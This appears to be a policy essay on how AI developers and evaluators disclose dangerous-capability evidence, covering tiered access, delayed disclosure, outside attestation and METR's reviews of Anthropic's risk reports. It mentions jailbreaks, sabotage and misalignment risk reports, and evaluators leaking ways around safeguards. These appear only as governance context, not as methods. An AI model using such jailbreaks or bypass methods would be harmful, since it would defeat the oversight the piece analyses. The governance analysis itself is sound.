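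Confidentiality law governs access to census records and requires researchers to keep them secret. By contrast, an evaluator's access to a developer's evidence usually depends on a contract, and the developer can choose whom to invite and refuse to renew it after a critical review.

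## Tiered access: different detail for different audiences

With tiered access, a statistical agency can publish a coarse table and let a few approved researchers use the confidential records behind it. AI evaluators can similarly publish a summary, give government institutes more detail, and tell only the developer how to reproduce a flaw. This avoids some of the hardest choices about what to publish, but evaluators must then decide whom to trust with the details.

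### The Five Safes

Agencies often plan such access with the Five Safes, a framework that the UK's Office for National Statistics developed in 2003 for a secure research facility. *The 'Five Safes'* (Ritchie) gives a question for each of the framework's five parts. *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework* (Green and Ritchie, 2023) shows how an agency might answer those questions for three versions of the same dataset.

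| Part | Question | Open download | Licensed download | Secure facility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | Is this use of the data appropriate? | No check | Online application | Human review |
| People | Can the agency trust the users? | No check | Licence | Compulsory training |
| Settings | Does the facility limit unauthorised use? | No control | Online guidance | Isolated computers |
| Data | How much could the data themselves reveal? | Full anonymisation | Little detail, for example on location | Only names and other direct identifiers removed |
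| Outputs | Could the results reveal confidential facts? | No check | No check | Staff review everything |

"Safe" here is a matter of degree. Nobody controls the users of the open download, so its data need heavy protection. The records in the secure facility can stay almost intact because every other control there is strong.

The Five Safes framework gives no guidance on how to answer its questions. Green and Ritchie imagine a data holder who skips the ethics review, gives records to people it trusts, and takes their word that they will be careful. This plan uses the framework but is still bad. The National Academies report another criticism, that the framework offers no way to measure risk, including the risk that builds up over repeated releases. Green and Ritchie reply that any measurement would depend on guesses about an attacker's motives, knowledge and resources, so it would look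 more precise than it was. Their reply seems right for evaluation reports too, where the guesses would be even rougher.

### Inside a research data centre

The Census Bureau and partner institutions run a network of secure laboratories in the United States called Federal Statistical Research Data Centers. Applicants need an approved project, a background investigation and fingerprinting. The Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* (2025) gives an expected approval time of 12 to 24 weeks. Researchers also take on a lifelong duty of secrecy. Breaking it carries a penalty of up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both, according to the Census Bureau's *The Researcher Handbook* (2026).

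The laboratory's computers have no hard drives and no internet connection, and the records stay on the Bureau's central servers. Researchers may not remove handwritten notes or let in a colleague who has forgotten a badge. They may not discuss unreviewed results outside the laboratory, even with members of their own team. Even revealing that a particular company is in the data counts as a disclosure.

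Under the Census Bureau's *FSRDC Disclosure Avoidance Review Procedures* (2024), staff check all results, computer programs and written summaries before releasing them. The researcher submits the results with a memo and statistics on the sample behind each figure, and should allow at least six weeks for an answer. Staff keep a running count of what each project has released, so nobody can avoid a stricter review by splitting a large request into small ones. They discourage researchers from taking out intermediate results that won't be published, because several slightly different versions of the same table can reveal more than the final one. Researchers who need only the direction of an effect and whether it is statistically significant can use a faster route.

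The Five Safes don't separately address what happens when an agency rejects an applicant, but American law does. *44 U.S.C. § 3583* requires federal statistical agencies to use a common application form, with admission criteria, time limits and an appeals process. Young (2022), as director of the White House budget office, put this into effect in *Establishment of Standard Application Process Requirements on Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units*. NCSES, the federal centre that manages the process, reports in its *Standard Application Process Annual Report for 2025* (2026) that researchers made 317 applications that year. Agencies took an average of 53 days to review single-agency applications, against a limit of 84.

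### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum published its three tiers for biological evaluations in March 2025. The trusted tier, between the public and private ones, is for government agencies, selected researchers, other AI developers, important vendors and organisations that help these groups share information. Items marked with an asterisk may change tier depending on the results.

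| Tier | Item | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Research question | Must not reveal a hazardous threat model |
| Public | Scientific domain | The subfield may stay private |
| Public | General methods | Type of test, and for benchmarks one question with hazardous parts removed |
| Public | Methods for public benchmarks | In full |
| Public | Participants | Expertise and experience with the model |
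| Public | Models tested* | No undue attention to especially vulnerable models |
| Public | Sample tasks* | Harmless ones only |
| Public | Analysis method* | No details that point to a capability for misuse |
| Public | Main findings* | General risk level, with and without safeguards |
| Public | Results on public benchmarks | In full |
| Public | Limitations | Including statistical power and possible biases |
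| Trusted | Full threat models* | Mostly private for the gravest threats |
| Trusted | Detailed methods | Including sensitive or proprietary test material |
| Trusted | Detailed interpretation* | Some may be public in general terms |
| Trusted | Elicitation methods* | Effort or general principles may be public |
| Private | Specific vulnerabilities* | Wider release after a fix or a set time |
| Private | Training data | Developers may say what they left out |
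| Private | Private test sets | May go to trusted evaluators in some cases |

The Forum notes in its footnotes that experts may still disagree about where any of these items belongs. The clearest dispute is over elicitation methods, which the Forum kept out of the public tier under a general rule of sharing something more widely only when confidence is high that doing so is safe. Under this rule, an item is kept from wider release when experts disagree about its safety, just as it would be if they agreed it was dangerous.

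The Forum would also keep the detailed methods of uplift trials within trusted networks or fully private. Readers would still learn who took part and how participants did without the model. But the public would be less able to check these trials than other evaluations, even though uplift trials are the best evidence of what a model would let someone do.

The private tier covers how to exploit a particular model. If a report discloses only that some model can be exploited, without identifying the model or the method, the Forum would let trusted networks see it but not the public. If AISI's 2024 finding that five unnamed models were all vulnerable to basic jailbreaks had come from a biological evaluation, this rule would probably have kept it from the public. That seems too strict, because the finding showed that safeguards across the industry were weak and gave attackers little they couldn't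 have learned in an afternoon.

### The government network's three audiences

The 2026 guidance that ISED wrote for the government testers' network also describes three audiences for test results. The public gets enough information to understand a result. Trusted actors, such as governments, designated evaluation networks and independent oversight bodies, may get more sensitive information under "appropriate controls". Developers or owners of the tested system may get detailed findings, including its vulnerabilities, so they can fix them.

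The Forum starts from how widely each piece of information can safely be shared, while ISED starts from what each audience needs. In practice, the two approaches often lead to the same decisions. Under either one, an evaluator would send a working jailbreak to the model's developer but not to the public, and would describe a hazardous test set in general terms without releasing it.

The Forum and ISED differ most over rival companies. The Forum includes other AI developers in the trusted network, whereas none of ISED's examples of trusted actors is a company. One reason to include rivals is that a jailbreak that works on one model may also work on theirs. To guard against that, they need the jailbreak method, but they have less need for the full threat model or a detailed interpretation of the scores.

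Each scheme also counts its own authors among the trusted parties. The Forum, whose members are AI companies, gives itself as an example of a network through which evaluators might share private test sets. ISED names the members of its own network as suitable recipients of jailbreak methods. Both may well be good choices, but neither scheme explains how an outsider could confirm that.

### What the tiers leave unspecified

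The Five Safes, together with the law on appeals, show how much an evaluator would still have to settle before using either scheme.

| Question | Research data centres | Forum and ISED |
|---|---|---|
| Who admits people? | The Census Bureau | Unspecified |
| For what purpose? | One approved project | A need to know, for some material |
| Where do they see the material? | An isolated laboratory | ISED suggests secure transmission; the Forum gives no rule |
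| Who checks what they publish? | Bureau staff | Unspecified |
| Who hears appeals? | Agencies must have an appeals process | Unspecified |
| What happens if they leak? | Fines or prison | Unspecified |

Most of the detail in the Forum's scheme concerns one of the five parts, the data. This is understandable in a preliminary document, and developers could easily fill some of the gaps, for example by publishing their admission criteria.

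Checking what researchers publish is harder. Suppose a trusted researcher sees a model's scores for stages A to D, then writes an article urging developers to make their models refuse more questions about stage B. She has quoted nothing confidential, but attackers can infer that the model helps most with stage B. A research data centre would have reviewed the article before publication.

If the developer reviews the article, it can remove criticism along with hazardous details. Census officials have less reason to do this, since studies of subjects such as wages seldom embarrass them. It would be better for an evaluator to have someone outside the company check the article, with the power to remove hazardous details but not to change the conclusion. This reviewer would also need a record of everything earlier visitors had published, because two articles that are harmless separately can together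 reveal a hidden score.

Researchers who are denied access need a way to appeal. A developer that turns down a critical researcher may have a good security reason or may simply dislike criticism, and the researcher can't find out which without a written reason and a review by someone else.

### The H5N1 papers of 2011–12

Biologists have already seen a restricted tier recommended when none existed. In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, reported that they had made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. They submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work.

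The plan was to give those details to people with a legitimate need, such as health officials watching for dangerous mutations in wild viruses, but nobody had a system for this. Someone would have had to hold the papers, decide which scientists in which countries qualified, and comply with each country's laws on exports and official records. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting concluded that such a system couldn't be set up quickly enough, and favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

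In March, the board changed its advice, backing Kawaoka's revised paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both had appeared in full by the end of June. The board changed its advice partly because no restricted channel existed, but also because the authors had clarified their manuscripts and it had heard new evidence that knowing the mutations could help with surveillance. A restricted tier would still have given the board an alternative to hiding the details from health officials or showing them to everyone.

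The board has not become a regular channel since then. RAND's *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* cites Snyder and colleagues, who argue that the government has rarely consulted the board on difficult experiments, although advising on them was part of its intended role, and that the board stopped giving such help after the H5N1 dispute.

### The protein-design paper of 2025

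Wittmann and colleagues had a tiered-access channel ready when *Science* published their *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening against Generative Protein Design Tools* in October 2025. The Microsoft study, whose text had kept getting shorter during review, found that AI tools could redesign proteins of concern in ways that DNA screening software sometimes missed.

The paper gives the general method and results, while a nonprofit called the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) controls access to the sensitive data and code. Researchers apply to IBBIS, which considers who they are and what they want the material for. Approved researchers sign an agreement on how they will use the material, which is divided into tiers by how hazardous it is. The arrangement also provides for releasing material that is no longer dangerous, and for another organisation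 to take over if IBBIS can't continue.

This arrangement answers several questions that the Forum and ISED leave open, and it means Microsoft doesn't decide alone who may check its work. Evaluators could copy it fairly directly for test questions and transcripts, because a third party can hold those files. It would work less well for access to the model itself, which usually only the developer can provide.

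IBBIS still has to judge each applicant, and a signed agreement is a weaker deterrent than a prison sentence. Bureau staff can check everything a researcher does with data in a laboratory, but nobody can do that once an approved researcher has downloaded a file from IBBIS. Under the Five Safes, IBBIS could make up for this by giving each researcher less data, or by letting them run their analysis on its own computers.

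### Delay as a tier

An evaluator can also give different audiences the same information at different times. Security researchers often tell a software company about a flaw, wait for a fix, and then publish the details. Users can then get the fix by the time attackers read about the flaw, and other researchers can learn from the mistake.

The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, delays publication of flaws that have a feasible technical fix. If the system is already available to the public, Transluce will generally wait no more than 60 days after telling the developer, unless both sides agree to an extension and the developer is making a real effort. The Forum's example of a set delay is 12 months. A short deadline pressures a developer that might otherwise leave the flaw unfixed, but 60 days may be too short if the fix requires retraining a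 model.

Transluce treats most problems with a model's behaviour, such as flattery or manipulation, differently. Many have no quick fix, and publishing early may help people choose a safer product without helping attackers much. Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer first.

Delaying publication helps if the developer can fix the flaw before an attacker finds it. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that an attacker discovers the flaw independently, and the developer needs three months to fix it. Waiting for the fix leaves a 14% chance that an attacker finds it first. Publishing at once would give every attacker who reads the report up to three months to exploit the flaw.

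Now suppose the finding is a method in biology, which no developer can fix. Waiting 12 months leaves a 46% chance that an attacker discovers it anyway, and after publication everyone else has it too. The delay helps only if defenders use the year to make the method less dangerous, such as by developing a treatment or improving screening. Wittmann and colleagues faced both kinds of problem. They worked with screening companies to improve the software before publishing, but no update could make the redesigned proteins harmless, so some of the data went into managed access.

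AI evaluations also find some problems that can be fixed and some that can't. A developer can block a jailbreak on a model it runs itself, but can't recall copies that people have downloaded. Transluce therefore allows itself to withhold hazardous details for longer, or indefinitely, when nobody can feasibly fix the system. A threat model can't be fixed either, so an evaluator who promises to publish one after a year should be able to explain what will have changed by then.

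### HAWK and the December findings

Two disclosures about cryptography in 2026 show how much depends on whether a fix is available. On July 28 Anthropic openly published an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers couldn't forge. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* describes how a researcher and the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found the attack in 60 hours, after HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The attack effectively halves the strength of a key, which is measured in bits. Each bit doubles an attacker's work, so going from 128 bits to 64, for example, makes the work about 18 billion billion times smaller.

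Nobody had deployed HAWK, so there were no users to protect or systems to patch. Its designers withdrew it the next day, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. Withholding the attack might have let the government standardise a weak scheme.

In the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, issued on December 5, the two companies took the opposite approach. They had told the US government about other weaknesses they had found, restricted access to the findings, and were adding safeguards to prevent their models from helping to develop new attacks. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The statement did not announce a pause in their cryptography research, although *The New York Times* had reported a few days earlier that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause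 it and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

The restriction is easy to defend if the weaknesses affect cryptography that people already use. Replacing that cryptography in banks, phones and government systems could take years, and even a perfect replacement would not protect encrypted messages that someone had already recorded and could read later. If the weaknesses affect only proposed schemes, as with HAWK, the case for secrecy is much weaker. The public can't judge whether the restriction is justified without knowing at least what kind of system is at risk.

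The choice of recipient matters as well. The National Security Agency protects American communications but also intercepts foreign ones, so it may have reasons both to fix a weakness and to keep it quiet. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, argued for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, a restricted tier mainly gives people time to replace what is broken. The companies could make their restriction more credible by stating what would end it, such as a date or the adoption of a replacement.

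### Leaks, exclusion and conflicts of interest

A restricted tier becomes less secure as it grows. If each member has an independent 1% chance of leaking in a year, a group of 10 has about a 10% chance of at least one leak, and a group of 50 has about a 39% chance. The real figures are unknown, but even a small group can leak quickly. Parts of the White House's unpublished evaluation framework, for example, reached Axios within weeks.

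In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) say that outside evaluators could leak a method for getting around safeguards, misuse a version of the model that never refuses, or accidentally carry one company's secrets to another. They think leaks are unlikely, and that companies can borrow precautions from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, rooms for reading documents on site, and records of which files each person opened. These measures would take staff time, which companies may be reluctant to spare.

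The same precautions make it possible to give a few people a lot of detail. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access to a model. At the lowest, an evaluator can only ask the model questions and read its answers, and gets minimal information about how the developer built and tested it. At the highest, the evaluator can examine the model's internal workings and train it further, and gets comprehensive information about its development and testing. An evaluator with little access may miss a dangerous capability, so tight security can reduce safety. Short testing periods also limit what evaluators can find. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, and AISI each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025.

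Evaluators who get a week of access are still better off than those who get none. Researchers have no right to enter a research data centre, and the Census Bureau admits those whose work it expects to help its own programmes. The law on applications did not stop four agencies from pausing reviews, postponing application periods or removing datasets from the catalogue in 2025. No comparable law covers a university group that wants to see an AI developer's evidence, and the group may not even know that it has been passed over.

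The best answer to this objection is to keep the public tier as full as possible, so that people need special access only for hazardous details. Tiered access makes a report worse if the evaluator moves sample sizes or human scores into the trusted tier just because that tier exists.

The membership of the trusted network may be a bigger problem than leaks. If a developer shares the details of a weak test only with a few government agencies and other developers, most of the people able to criticise it are competitors whose own tests may have similar weaknesses. They might be glad to expose a rival, but they might also prefer a tacit agreement not to examine each other's tests too closely, and outsiders couldn't tell which was happening.

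Non-disclosure agreements can make this worse. Transluce warns that they may prevent it from following its own disclosure policy, although it promises to follow the spirit of the policy as far as it can. An evaluator bound by such an agreement may know that a company's public summary is misleading and be unable to say so.

RAND's framework has an independent review entity that works alongside an organisation's leadership, so the people who produced a finding don't decide alone whether to release it. A trusted network for AI evaluations could have a similar body decide admissions and appeals, and could publish its list of members. Companies could still share jailbreaks with each other directly, since they need to act on them quickly. To judge whether a developer's test supports its conclusion, the network needs members who don't sell models and are free to disagree publicly.

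## Outside reviewers who vouch for redacted evidence

Some outside reviewers who see restricted evidence can tell the public what it shows. Such a statement is an attestation. It can be as narrow as "we counted the questions, and there are 120" or as broad as "we agree that the risk is low".

### The premises of an attestation

An attestation gives readers good reason to trust a conclusion only if four things are true.

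1. The reviewer saw the material that the developer withheld.
2. The reviewer is competent to judge it.
3. The reviewer was free to disagree in public.
4. Readers can check the other three.

The developer usually controls what a reviewer sees. A reviewer who reads only the unredacted report can judge whether its reasoning is coherent, but not whether its figures are right. Even a reviewer who sees the data can't ask about a test with embarrassing results if nobody has told them about it.

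A reviewer may not be competent to judge every part of an evaluation, because it draws on several kinds of expertise. A virologist may see that the test questions are unrealistic but not notice that the testers wrote poor prompts. Evaluation methods are also new, so two competent reviewers may interpret the same evidence differently.

A contract may let the developer edit a review or stop its publication. Reviewers may also soften their criticism unasked, because they need the developer's money or hope to be invited back. The table uses invented numbers to show how much this matters to readers who start out 50% sure that the hidden evidence supports the developer's conclusion and then see a favourable review.

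| Who reviewed the evidence | Chance of a favourable review if the evidence is good | Chance if the evidence is poor | Readers' confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One competent reviewer, free to disagree | 95% | 10% | 90% |
| Three such reviewers, but the developer blocks unfavourable reviews | Nearly 100% | 27% | 79% |
| One reviewer who needs the developer's business | 95% | 60% | 61% |

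The confidence figures assume that readers know which row applies. If they don't, they may feel 90% sure when they should be only 61% sure. A veto does most of its harm by keeping reviews from being published. If the developer announces each review before it starts, readers will notice when one is missing.

Readers can often find out who paid a reviewer and whether that reviewer has criticised the developer before. Checking what the reviewer saw is much harder. A reviewer who has promised confidentiality can describe the material only in outline, so readers mostly have to take the reviewer's word for what they saw.

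Reviewers can also leak. METR (2026), the nonprofit evaluator, reported two security incidents of its own that year. In March, attackers stole a key to public AI models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information either time, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

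### Attestation in the STREAM standard

STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, lets a developer omit a sensitive detail without losing marks if an independent party has seen the detail and attests to it. For example, a developer might withhold the prompts it used to draw out a model's abilities, and a government institute might confirm that it has read them and that they match the developer's general description. Without this rule, a developer could get full marks only by publishing material that might help an attacker.

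The rule works best for plain facts. If the institute confirms that the testers spent 200 hours on elicitation, readers know nearly as much as if they had seen the timesheets. If it confirms that the elicitation was thorough, readers learn only that one group of experts thought so, and other experts might have wanted 500 hours. When reviewers vouch for a judgement, their statement is more useful if it also gives whatever facts behind the judgement they can publish.

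### Anthropic's rules on redaction and review

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets out how outsiders should review the redactions in its risk reports. Version 3.4, in force from July 8, 2026, commits the company to keeping redactions to a minimum and disclosing each one, but its list of possible grounds for redaction is open-ended. At least 200 employees receive the final report without redactions, and they can object if they think too much has been removed from the public version.

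An outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". The policy defines a highly capable model as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automating AI research. A report is significantly redacted if someone who reads only the public version couldn't meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps govern the company, can also request a review at any time, though that review may be private.

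The first condition leaves a large gap for dangerous capability evaluations. A model that crosses one of Anthropic's thresholds for chemical or biological weapons counts as "highly capable" only if it has also crossed the threshold for AI research. Anthropic could therefore redact most of its evidence on biological weapons without having to bring in an outside reviewer.

Anthropic also decides for itself whether it has met the conditions. METR thought it plausible that the models in the August 2026 report had already crossed the research threshold, although Anthropic had placed them below it. If a company has to seek review only after it finds that it has crossed a threshold, it won't have to seek review when it wrongly concludes that it hasn't.

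The rules for choosing reviewers are stricter. Reviewers must know how dangerous capability tests can mislead and should have reasons to be candid. A team whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies would not qualify. Neither the reviewing organisation nor its individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers may not have close personal relationships with anyone there. The Trust must approve the choice.

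Anthropic sends the report to a reviewer within a week of giving it to its board, and asks for public comments within 30 days. It may remove material from the reviewer's copy only to comply with the law or protect its legal rights, not merely because the material is sensitive. The reviewer judges the report and answers four questions about the redactions.

| Subject | What the reviewer has to address |
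|---|---|
| Scope | What kind of material did Anthropic remove, and how much? |
| Justification | Does the reviewer agree with the reasons Anthropic gave in public? |
| Balance | Do the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency? |
| Materiality | Do any redactions bear on the reviewer's disagreements with the report? |

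Materiality is probably the most useful of the four to readers, because it separates trivial redactions from those that hide something central to a dispute. As written, it covers only disagreements, but readers also need to know when a reviewer agrees with Anthropic because of something on a redacted page.

Reviewers must not disclose confidential details, such as a model's design, cost or size. They may publish anything else, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

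### METR's earlier reviews

METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's reports before autumn 2026. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts so METR could compare them. Anthropic also shared an unredacted version for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6.

Readers can judge whether a reviewer feels free to disagree by checking whether it has disagreed before. In May, METR (2026) published a critical review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. Much of Anthropic's case rested on a survey of its own staff, which METR thought was too small and badly framed to show much. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

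METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied partly on its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and on the lack of any public report of the model automating research in an important field. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed. An attestation that gave only METR's verdict would have hidden this, so reviewers should state separately whether a conclusion is right and whether the developer's evidence supports it.

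METR also wrote an updated review covering the changes it expected Anthropic to make, but told readers to rely on the original. Publishing both let readers see the criticism as it stood before Anthropic responded.

The February report also had a gap that the four questions about redactions would not reveal. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions. But the report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including the full survey, internal tests of AI research ability and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out. A reviewer assigned to assess redactions may never consider evidence that the company left out altogether.

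In other projects, METR has told readers that redactions made little difference. Lucas Sato of METR listed what it had removed from its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report. None of this affected METR's conclusions. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered four companies in early 2026, METR said that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions except where the report noted it. Readers who trust METR have little reason to worry about redactions like these.

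### The reviews of October and November 2026

METR published one review of Anthropic's August risk report in October and another in November, along with a longer assessment of how fast the company was progressing. The terms varied a lot.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They read only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's checks. METR expected these older terms to change.

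Five days earlier, the company had announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, so that outsiders could understand its systems nearly as well as it does. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment, desks in Anthropic's offices and the use of internal tools. Anthropic kept the power to require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

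METR's team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, on the November assessment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team's size at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees. The team interviewed about fifteen people at the company and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

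| | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks from misaligned models | Speed of AI progress at Anthropic |
| Material | Internal risk report only | Internal data, documents and interviews |
| Anthropic's powers | Veto and redaction | Redaction of any non-public information |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR's access was good but incomplete. Brinsa writes that it exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the company's unreleased models and did not get to. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also lists the lack of unrestricted access to internal systems among the assessment's important limitations.

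METR's main finding was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. In METR's main analysis, the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

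Readers can follow the argument about the index, but it is consistent with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. The team's conclusion of "about twice" also drew on evidence that readers can't see. Brinsa quotes METR as acknowledging that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

Anthropic had the right to redact, and in return METR had the right to disclose whether the company had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on what it removed. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. It warned that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they hid.

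The first three premises hold fairly well for this assessment. METR saw a great deal, specialises in this kind of measurement, and publicly disagreed with Anthropic in its companion review of the August report. Its disclosures also let readers check more than most attestations do. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. The METR team was not unanimous. Readers cannot rule out that another competent team would have settled on 1.5 from the same evidence.

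It seems reasonable to conclude from the assessment that Anthropic's progress had sped up a good deal and that its public wording in August was too reassuring. The exact rate is much less certain. Anthropic's agreement with the finding adds only a little support, because a company embarrassed by a result that suggests growing danger may still gain from a reputation for rapid progress.

This evidence concerned research methods and trade secrets, not weapons. Reviewers of a biological evaluation would be in much the same position, but the reasons for secrecy would differ. Anthropic could perhaps publish much of this evidence in a year or two, because research methods lose commercial value as rivals catch up, whereas a dangerous laboratory method might stay dangerous for decades. But a developer has less commercial reason to hide weapons results from a government institute, so a second or third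 reviewer might be easier to arrange.

### The British committee's request

On November 27, 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic asking to see what METR had seen. He gave the company until December 4 to provide the full report or explain each redaction (Faisal, 2026, *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*).

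Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter on the day of the deadline. The only reason White gave for any of the redactions was that the information was commercially very sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers. White said Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, and accepted that withholding the evidence "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." White called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

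Byrne (2026) replied the same day, narrowing his request to a copy that the committee would keep confidential, and asked for it by December 11. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a committee in confidence. He wrote that the committee needed evidence to judge the risks to the country, and that Anthropic itself had called the findings serious. He added that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

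Byrne is right that White's letter mainly gives reasons against publication, and rivals can't learn from a confidential copy they never see. The best argument for refusing the committee a confidential copy is the risk of a leak, which White didn't mention. That risk grows with each new reader, and if the committee gets a copy, other countries' legislatures might ask for one too. If Anthropic is right that the details would speed up its rivals, a leak could also make AI progress harder to control, which the committee presumably doesn't want.

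The committee would probably learn little from the raw evidence without expert help, since METR's own specialists found it hard to interpret. It could choose a technical adviser and ask Anthropic to let that person read the unredacted report at the company's offices and tell members whether METR's conclusions follow from it. Fewer people would see the secrets, and the public would get a second opinion from someone neither Anthropic nor METR had picked.

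### Minimum conditions for reviewers

Working out the terms of each METR review takes some effort, and most readers won't try. A common standard would make this easier. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that study and test AI systems, has one called AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations.

These headings correspond fairly closely to three of the four premises: the reviewer's freedom to disagree, what the reviewer saw, and what readers can check. The fourth, competence, is harder to turn into a minimum condition because there is no agreed test for it. Such a standard also can't settle how much evidence has to be public. Anthropic's redactions would be a problem for readers even if METR had met every condition on independence and access.

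### Cotra's case for public evidence

Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outside evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can instead of asking people to trust their verdicts. She works at METR but was giving her own views, about six weeks before METR published the November assessment. She was writing about the risk that humans lose control of AI, not about weapons.

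She thinks it is premature to talk of outsiders "verifying" companies' safety claims, because most are too vague to verify or disprove. Evaluators should act more like scientists, forming hypotheses and looking for evidence. Readers will usually have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying about what it saw, but they shouldn't have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions, because with enough evidence they can form their own.

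Cotra gives three benefits of publishing the evidence. AI companies would learn about each other's safety practices in enough detail to copy and test them, which is legally and socially difficult to arrange in private. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain than company staff from moving fast, could join the debate. People could also judge the evaluators, so it would be harder for companies to get away with hiring friendly ones.

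A strong objection to relying on attestation alone is that outsiders can't tell a careful evaluator from a lenient one if both publish only verdicts, and a company has every reason to choose the lenient one. Published evidence lets other experts catch mistakes, and an evaluator that makes too many will lose its reputation.

The first benefit conflicts with Anthropic's reason for its redactions, since Cotra wants competitors to learn from the evidence and Anthropic wants to stop them. The conflict is smaller when the evidence is about safety practices, such as how a company monitors its models, because almost everyone gains if rivals copy those. It is greater when the evidence also shows how to build better models faster, as much of METR's evidence about the pace of research probably did.

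Cotra accepts that redactions and limited staff time make full openness impossible. For its investigation of a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. Cotra still thinks careful readers of METR's report can interpret the findings about as well as she can.

Her argument is weakest for details that would help someone build a weapon, because publishing them so that outside scientists can check the work also gives them to attackers. But much of the evidence in a biological evaluation is harmless, such as sample sizes, human scores and what the reviewers disagreed about. An evaluator could publish all of that and ask readers to trust it only on the rest.

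### Narrower claims for hidden evidence

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people who can't show their evidence should claim less. NeurIPS is one of the main AI research conferences. The proposal covers papers that use evidence to argue that an advanced model is safe enough, below a threshold or ready for release. The rules generally wouldn't apply to a paper that reports a benchmark score without drawing such a conclusion from it.

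Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that AI safety has reversed a normal rule of science, under which researchers usually face stronger demands for openness when their claims have larger consequences. Outsiders can often rerun an ordinary AI benchmark, but they get little more than a paragraph of prose about a test of whether a model helps with weapons. Vishwarupe and colleagues use the April 2026 release of Claude Mythos Preview as their example because they consider it the most cooperative disclosure currently available. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and outside bodies published their own evaluations, yet nobody outside could reproduce the main safety claims.

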